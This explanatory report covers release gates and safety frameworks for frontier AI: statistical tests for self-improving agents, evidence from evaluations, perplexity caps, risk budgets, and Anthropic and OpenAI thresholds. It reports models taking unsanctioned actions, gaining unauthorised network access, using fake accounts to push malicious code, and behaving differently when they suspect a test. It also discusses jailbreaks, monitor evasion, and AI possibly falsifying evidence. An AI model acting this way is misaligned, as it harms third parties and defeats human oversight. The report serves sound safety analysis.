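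If a company wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, it can allow attempt number k a false-pass rate of 5% divided by k(k + 1). That gives 2.5% for the first attempt, about 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Each attempt uses up its share of the 5%, even if the change fails. The rates never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are, so the total error stays within that limit. This holds even if the attempts depend on each other, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

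Each test can be run as a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and gives the old and new versions the same fresh questions. On each question, it bets half its current stake on the new version. If only the new version answers correctly, the stake grows by half, and if only the old version does, the stake halves. If both are right or both are wrong, the stake stays the same. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

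On the first attempt, the new version passes if the stake reaches 40, for which ten wins in a row would be enough. On the tenth attempt, the stake must reach 2,200, which takes nineteen wins in a row. Testers can check the stake after every question and stop as soon as it is high enough, without raising the chance of error.

Wu and colleagues also tried the approach on an image classifier, with a different test of fixed length. In each of two rounds, they trained three versions, picked the one that did best on a development set, and compared it with the current version on images from a separate pool. The first winner gained 11.7 percentage points on the development images and 11.9 on the separate ones, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the development images but nothing on the separate ones, so the gate kept the current version. Two attempts are too few to show how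 often the method makes mistakes.

In a larger simulated exercise, a system repeatedly adjusted a method for numerical calculation. Adjustments were accepted either after a quick check on eight tasks or only after also passing a full confirmation test. With the quick check alone, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one adjustment that was not an improvement. When confirmation was also required, no run did, but testing took about nine times as many evaluations. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers from the calculation, the quick check made no errors either, so confirmation added evaluations without preventing any errors.

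*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to several candidates at once, with one error limit for the whole batch. This addresses the problem of the 20 useless changes. The method accepts a named candidate, finds that none is good enough, or runs out of its testing allowance and keeps the old version. All candidates face the tasks in the same random order, so the old version needs to run only once on each task. In six recorded experiments in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, the method made no wrong decisions and needed 19% of the possible scores on average. Its guarantee does not extend to tasks outside the fixed set.

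New tasks are therefore still necessary. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, require fresh reference data after every accepted change, because their rule compares gains on tasks the current version fails with possible losses on tasks it gets right, and both groups change with each version. Even fresh data may not be enough if the system can make itself more complex without limit. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that general guarantees of learning from data survive self-modification only if the models the system can turn itself into have a fixed limit on their complexity. Its proposed gate requires both a margin of improvement on validation data and a cap on complexity.

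### Why a stricter gate is not always safer

A gate that rejects every update never accepts a harmful change, but it also blocks updates that would repair faults in the current version. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured this trade-off. They let agents revise their own harnesses for 30 rounds on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems. They used two models and ran each combination of model and problem set five times, for a total of 900 rounds per gate.

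The simplest gate accepts any candidate with a higher score. The test from *PACE* (2026) limits the chance of error in each decision but not over the whole run. Two gates based on the work of Wu and colleagues limit the chance of any error in the run. Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted updates that are bad. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

| What the gate does | Final gain, in percentage points | Share of accepted updates that were not improvements |
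|---|---|---|
| Accepts any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| Limits error in each decision (*PACE*) | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Limits any error in the run, more permissive version | 2.8 | 0% (three updates accepted) |
| Limits any error in the run, stricter version | 0 | No updates accepted |
| Limits the share of bad updates (TRUST) | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two strictest gates made no errors because they accepted almost nothing. The 200 validation examples were too few to meet their standards of evidence. Accepting any version with a higher score worked surprisingly well on average, but the agents sometimes lost part of their gains. In one combination, the drop from a peak to a later low averaged 8.5 points. TRUST kept that drop below 0.3 points in every combination.

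TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to make the agent worse by ten points or more. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reused test questions, and Gao and colleagues cannot calculate the exact size of that correction from the data.

TRUST compares each candidate with the latest version and tolerates smaller losses, so these losses could add up over successive versions, which a fixed baseline is meant to prevent. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of decline, called "bio-creep", in medical software.

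Some errors that a strict gate prevents may not matter much. In another set of simulations, Wu and colleagues compared a budget for the whole run with a 5% limit on each test. The budget reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and the systems under the budget performed worse because they missed useful updates.

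Strict gates can also stop progress. Under Cai and colleagues' proposed rule, gains on failed tasks must exceed the largest permitted loss on the other tasks plus the measurement error. Suppose the permitted loss averages 3 points and the measurement error is 5. An agent that already scores about 92% can gain only about 8 more points, so even a candidate that does no harm could not pass. Measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst allows further progress, but the testing needed to confirm gains can grow as the gains shrink.

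Scrivens reaches a similar conclusion for gates that sort changes into safe and unsafe when the two groups look partly alike. To keep its total error within a fixed limit over a million rounds, such a gate must become so strict that, in one example, it accepts at most about 87 useful changes, while a proof-based verifier could accept about 500,000. These figures assume that the gate never gets better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. Wu and colleagues note that a gate can avoid a related restriction by collecting more evidence over time. A company that plans many rounds of self-improvement should therefore expect its testing costs to rise and should not rely on its original test suite.

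The same caution applies to Soni's rule that the system can always tighten its own policy. Soni tested this for harm on three held-out sets of recorded cases, and the tighter settings caught every problem that the default had missed and raised no false alarms. But real use may differ from those recordings, and a lower threshold could send people so many notifications that they stop reading them. Someone who fed the system false near misses might also cause it to block legitimate work until a person loosened the policy. Limiting how far the system can tighten its policy without review would reduce both risks.

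How strict a gate should be depends on whether the company can reverse the change. Revisions to an agent's instructions are easy to undo, so a limit on the share of bad updates seems reasonable, since the company can remove the few that get through. When a single mistake could release a model's weights, the company instead needs a limit on the chance of any error. Even that would not be enough, because these tests measure average performance. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases, so a change could pass every test and still cause such a loss.

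## What evidence should a gate demand, and how far can it be trusted?

A model can pass every test and still do serious harm, so the executive at a release gate needs more than test scores. The executive can ask for five kinds of evidence. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Behaviour tests check what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get around the company's filters and monitoring. Records of internal use show what the model did over weeks of real work. A safety case is a structured argument, based on the other four, that the risk is acceptably low.

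Some of this evidence does not exist before a model's first release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three parts of oversight: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The first decision about a model depends mostly on the audit. Later decisions can also draw on what monitors and investigators found, if the company kept good records.

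### Capability tests run out of difficulty

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though the company thought the effect was small. Repeated attempts can make a large difference. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and an attacker who can check the results needs only one success.

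A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group, suggests two checks. Testers can train the model further on the same kind of task and see whether hidden ability appears, and automated auditors can search the company's research for signs of such training.

Good tests also become too easy. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real faults in published software, and Anthropic reports that scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to nearly 100% in fifteen months. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Once models reach a test's ceiling, testers can't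 use their scores to tell whether a model is just past a threshold or far past it.

This has already affected a release decision. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which was then the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

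One subjective method is to ask staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The respondents could not repeat the same work without the model and compare.

In response, Anthropic stopped relying on the threshold judgement alone. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. Such a report has to explain what would stop a model from doing damage even if it had the ability, which requires evidence about the model's behaviour.

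### Behaviour tests and models that suspect them

A behaviour test gives the model a chance to do something wrong and records what it does. It can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. When AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, it asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer, in effect the human approver at somebody else's gate, into approving malicious code.

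The test shows that Mythos 5 could behave this way, but customers should not expect to see it at the test's rate of nine in 43 sessions, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the cyber safeguards Anthropic's general releases use were off.

A good result can be harder to interpret than a bad one, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. The model may have considered this without believing it, and a model that believes it is being tested may still behave as usual.

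Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion of being tested affects what it does. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored this high for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

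Suspecting a test could make a model behave more safely or less safely. It might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise fulfil, or take a risk it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nothing around it is real. The second may have happened in four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

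Testers could need far more runs to catch misbehavior if a model suspects it is being tested, as a worst case with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, about the rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's test. If it took every run to be real, 14 runs would give testers a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it instead suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8% of runs. Testers would then need about 370 runs for the same chance of catching it, and the model would have about a 45% chance of getting through 100 runs without misbehaving.

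Newer Claude models have behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the tests explains it. An executive would want to approve a model if training explains the improvement and hold it if test awareness does. Testers could help by running the same scenario with strong hints, weak hints and no hints that it is a test. If the model behaves much the same in every version, its suspicion that it is being tested matters less. This check only works if the version without hints seems real to the model, which gets harder to achieve as models get better at recognizing tests.

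### What safeguard tests and records add

Safeguard tests measure how much effort an attacker needs. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

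Requiring several hours of expert work is enough to discourage casual misuse. However, the first person to find a jailbreak can publish it, and others can then use it without repeating that work. The executive also needs to know how quickly the company would notice and block a new jailbreak, which a test of resistance does not measure.

Companies also need to retest their monitoring for each new model, because a monitor that worked well on the last model may miss more of what the next one does. Many companies now use one AI system to review the actions and written reasoning of another (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

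Much of what a company's internal records cover is real work, which a model has less reason to mistake for a test. But someone has to find the incidents in those records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations with the help of an AI agent and found three of the four incidents of unauthorised access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR.

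They contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody knew about the incident when Anthropic published its risk report on Opus 4.6 in February, so the people who made the decision did not have this evidence, even though it already existed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding them again is some evidence that the method works, though the staff who designed it already knew what those four looked like.

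If a complete search finds no serious incidents in a million sessions run by staff, the true rate is probably below about three in a million. But a popular product could handle that many sessions in a day, and some of its users would try to cause harm, which few employees do.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our research", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" of this kind. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

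At first, a developer can simply argue that the model isn't capable of sabotage. When that is no longer convincing, Anthropic expects developers to combine several arguments. They would argue that restricted access and code review leave the model few opportunities, and that monitoring would catch an attempt. They would also cite tests showing that the model could not carry out irreversible sabotage, which would usually mean sabotage that nobody noticed, and other evidence suggesting that it has no tendency to deceive its users.

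Laying out the argument lets the executive see which claims the conclusion depends on most and ask what would happen if one were false. She should also ask whether they could all be false for the same reason. If three arguments are independent and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong. If all three depend on behaviour tests that the model recognised as tests, that chance could be close to 10%.

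The weakness of a safety case is that it is an argument, usually made by people who want the release to go ahead. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its risk reports must state what risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. That makes the reasoning easier to challenge, but two careful readers could still reach opposite conclusions.

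### Evidence that AI helped to produce

Claude already grades much of the evidence about Claude, and it reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts. In its recommendations for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic says that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and might also be very good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. It says that analyses of threats from AI should then meet "very high evidentiary standards", and that analysts should carefully consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

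Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. It also does not say how to carry out the analysis. An obvious first step is to keep the original logs where no model can edit them and have people rerun some of the results. If AI had falsified 5% of the results in a report, rerunning 59 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified result. A random sample would probably miss a single false result, so people should always check the few results on which the decision depends.

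AI reviewers can help with this work, but the best-known figure on their performance comes from a different task. Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs. Those bugs had already caused trouble, so investigators knew what the reviewer should have found when they scored it.

Catching a third of past bugs is weak evidence of how often an AI reviewer would spot a bad safety case. At a release gate, the reviewer has to judge whether a model is safe to release, which nobody yet knows, rather than find a fault in a particular line of code. The past bugs were also presumably accidents, but a model hiding something would write code that looked right to the reviewer. If the reviewer were another version of the same model, the model could predict fairly well what would look right.

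Anthropic's essay does not give a false alarm rate either. Suppose one change in 1,000 has a serious bug, and the reviewer catches a third of those but also flags 2% of the sound changes. Only about one flag in 60 would point to a real bug, and people would soon stop reading them. If it raised few false alarms, the same reviewer would be well worth having as an extra check, but the absence of a flag would still not be a reason to approve a release, because the reviewer misses two-thirds of the serious bugs.

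### Perplexity as a yardstick

Someone has to decide how much risk or ability is too much, whatever evidence a gate collects. Most safety frameworks do this with a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Each item describes a harm people can understand, and testers know what to look for. However, somebody has to think of each danger in advance and build a test for it that stays hard enough as AI systems improve.

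In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes that developers instead compare their models by a single number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

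Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity has several advantages for a gate. It doesn't require an AI judge, and unlike many benchmarks, it has no 100% score beyond which it stops being useful. A company can also measure it before the model has tools or users, and use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

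A perplexity limit doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little in perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. Changes to an agent's instructions and tools don't affect perplexity at all, so a limit would have missed the gains of more than 20 percentage points that agents made by rewriting their own harnesses in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

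Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into methods that raise capability without lowering perplexity.

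Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised that concern on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the measure "an excellent research tool", but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of that later stage. That could make matters worse, because reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems. Lorica also cites Kaplan's point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then jump ahead once the limit rose.

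*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that companies could also game the measure. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite and it would appear very weak. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Other changes, such as training the model to predict several pieces of text at once, would be hard to classify as gaming.

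Pachocki acknowledges other problems. Companies divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and it's unclear which abilities appear at which value. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could make scores comparable by using a shared set of test texts. They prefer other ways of slowing development but support a limit, mainly because it would gain time and set a first standard that others could improve. They also consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

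For a release gate, perplexity seems most useful as a trigger for a full review. A company could agree to carry out that review whenever a new model reaches a set perplexity, before training it further. Perplexity cannot replace the review because it doesn't measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon or whether the safeguards work.

### A budget for risk

A third approach sets a limit on the risk itself. In the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors with access like an employee's would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit. The group's example is about 1% per company per month.

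The figure comes from assumptions that the group offers only for illustration. The group assumes that moving at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the risk comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

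The calculation holds if the transition lasts about 18 months, because three companies would then each run a 1% risk every month, or 54 times in all, for a total of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. If caution stretched the transition to three years, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 66%, not far below the risk of going at full speed. A monthly budget therefore also needs a cap on total risk, or it has to shrink as the transition gets longer.

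Aviation regulators accept far less risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1% per month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the loss would be far worse than a plane crash. The group itself calls its threshold "enormously high". It chose 1% based on what it thinks one country could achieve in a race, whereas the aviation limit is based on how safe an aircraft must be.

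Even so, a risk budget would reward precautions that the other yardsticks don't measure. A company could meet it by using a safer but less efficient design, or by paying for closer monitoring. If staff caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, withdrawing it could lower the estimated risk but wouldn't change its perplexity.

The main difficulty is that nobody can check a 1% estimate of the chance of losing control of AI against experience. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they fail, and they have records of many millions of flight hours. Assessors of AI would have to rely on the flawed tests, records and arguments described above. The group expects companies to press assessors for low numbers, and warns that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game.

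The result could also depend heavily on who the assessors are. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the average is about 2% and the company has to change its plans. If the most worried assessor is replaced by one who says 0.5%, the average falls to about 0.5% and the company passes without any change to its models.

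## What do the companies' safety frameworks require before a release?

Companies' safety frameworks set written rules for what happens when a model reaches a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it needs stronger safeguards. Depending on the framework and the threshold, reaching it may stop training, delay only general release, or stop nothing by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also make some of their rules depend on what competitors do.

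The rules can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. OpenAI was still applying thresholds from April 2025 when it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, in September 2026.

### Anthropic's promises and its recommendations

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) is voluntary and has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
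- A model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- A model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

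For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies, and what it thinks every developer should do. The second list is much more demanding. Under it, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe.

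For that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to fund unconventional security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It also plans to assess its models' behaviour regularly, and it wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic could complete these projects and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. Until it rewrote its framework in February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

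Anthropic keeps a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of targets that it describes as public goals, "not hard commitments", and it openly grades its progress. It can revise the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it missed them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals, by launching the security research projects and by finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

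The firm commitments are mostly procedural, such as publishing risk reports on time and explaining decisions in them. The clearest exception is Anthropic's promise to keep its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. These protections include filters on what the model will discuss and controls on who may bypass those filters.

### What a risk report has to cover, and when

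Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internally deployed models if their risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically included.

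Anthropic's report must set out the evidence and safeguards for each kind of threat, along with the residual risk and the case for accepting it. If the safeguards later differ from those described, Anthropic must either return to the earlier practice or disclose the change.

Anthropic does not publish a report with every release, so it has separate rules for models released between reports. Suppose it publishes one report in March and the next in September. If it releases a significantly more capable model in May, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks at the same time. If the model is only slightly better, the analysis can wait until September. Anthropic must compare each new model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, so several slight improvements cannot add up unnoticed.

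Anthropic's rule for internal models is looser. Once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may already be using the model by then, and the rule sets no deadline for making the determination.

Senior executives decide whether development and deployment can continue, and publishing a report does not stop either. The executives may approve a model that has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is a much weaker commitment than requiring a pause.

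### When AI research counts as automated

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

The second part requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise have expected and with the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

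Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one, not doubling the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, the computing power behind a model triples in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Growth of 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the original pace.

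The second part becomes harder to meet if automation improves training methods but cannot produce more chips. If computing power still triples each year, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three ordinary years of efficiency improvement in one, so efficiency research would have to go three times as fast to double overall progress. Doubling researchers' output would not be enough, and Anthropic warns against confusing that with doubling overall progress.

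The July 2026 revision also covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in computing power. If a chip shortage stopped computing power from growing, but AI raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to ninefold, total growth would stay at ninefold. Without AI it would have been threefold, so AI would have doubled the rate of progress relative to what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress would not have sped up and the other factors might keep cancelling out AI's contribution.

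That definition of acceleration is reasonable, but it could leave the company unprepared. If the chip shortage ended and computing power tripled again, growth would jump to 27-fold a year, or 1.5 times the old pace, without any further improvement in AI's research ability. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This resembles the second part of the threshold and is a strong reason for Anthropic to review the threshold, but it does not show that Anthropic has crossed it. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. The baselines also differ, because Claude was already writing much of Anthropic's code a year earlier.

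### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chose them using five criteria based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreparable.

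OpenAI's safety framework requires it to test every frontier model that it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. OpenAI also has to test an existing model when it significantly changes how people can use it, for example by publishing its weights or letting customers train it further. A minor update requires testing too if it turns out to be much more capable than expected.

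Automated tests come first, and scores set in advance indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do, and treats the result as a lower bound on its abilities. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can ask for slower studies by experts.

A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. OpenAI must have security controls while developing such a model and adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route to harm and needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

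To show that safeguards are adequate, OpenAI identifies the ways the harm could happen and argues that the safeguards address each one. It might argue that a malicious user would fail because the model reliably refuses, monitoring would catch the user in time, or only trusted people have access. It might show that a model would not cause harm on its own because the model lacks the ability, reliably follows instructions, or would be stopped by monitoring and restricted permissions.

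A model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise that in one of two ways:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

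OpenAI's requirements for the High level are somewhat unclear, because the general rule calls for adequate safeguards before deployment but the specific guidelines for self-improvement list only security controls. These controls include approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure and a way to reverse those changes. For cybersecurity at the same level, OpenAI also lists protections against misuse and, if many staff will use the model, against the model acting harmfully on its own.

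Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on such protections as a possible response to any model at High or Critical, but it does not say what the report would need to show for a model that does research. The omission seems odd, because a model that helps build its successors has better opportunities than most to cause lasting damage from inside the company. Security that prevents theft of the model does little to control what the model adds to the next training run.

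### A Critical model before the Critical standard

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, points out that Version 2 of the framework did not contain that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

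OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level, and it paused the activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by 1 September the company had confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

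OpenAI therefore set much of its Critical standard for cybersecurity when it already had a Critical model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists isolated computing environments, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring whenever the model uses tools. It also describes tests of the model's behaviour that can block internal deployment. OpenAI itself judged these measures sufficient, and the framework does not require an outsider to agree.

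OpenAI has not yet written its latest proposals into its rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it was still working on a framework to require this.

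Such a rule would move the gate much earlier, from the finished model to the training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, lists the company's safeguards in order from research to release: sandboxes during research, behaviour tests before internal use, and protections for public release.

The measures for Astra would cover only part of the problem at the Critical level for self-improvement. Isolation and encryption limit what a model can reach and who can steal it, but OpenAI's worry about self-improvement is that new abilities will appear faster than its oversight can identify the risks. More time between model generations and faster testing would help with that, but neither is a security control.

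### Is OpenAI's Critical threshold too late and too vague?

An essay from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold for self-improvement comes too late and that nobody can measure it. It also objects that OpenAI judges itself and that a clause about competitors lets it avoid its commitments.

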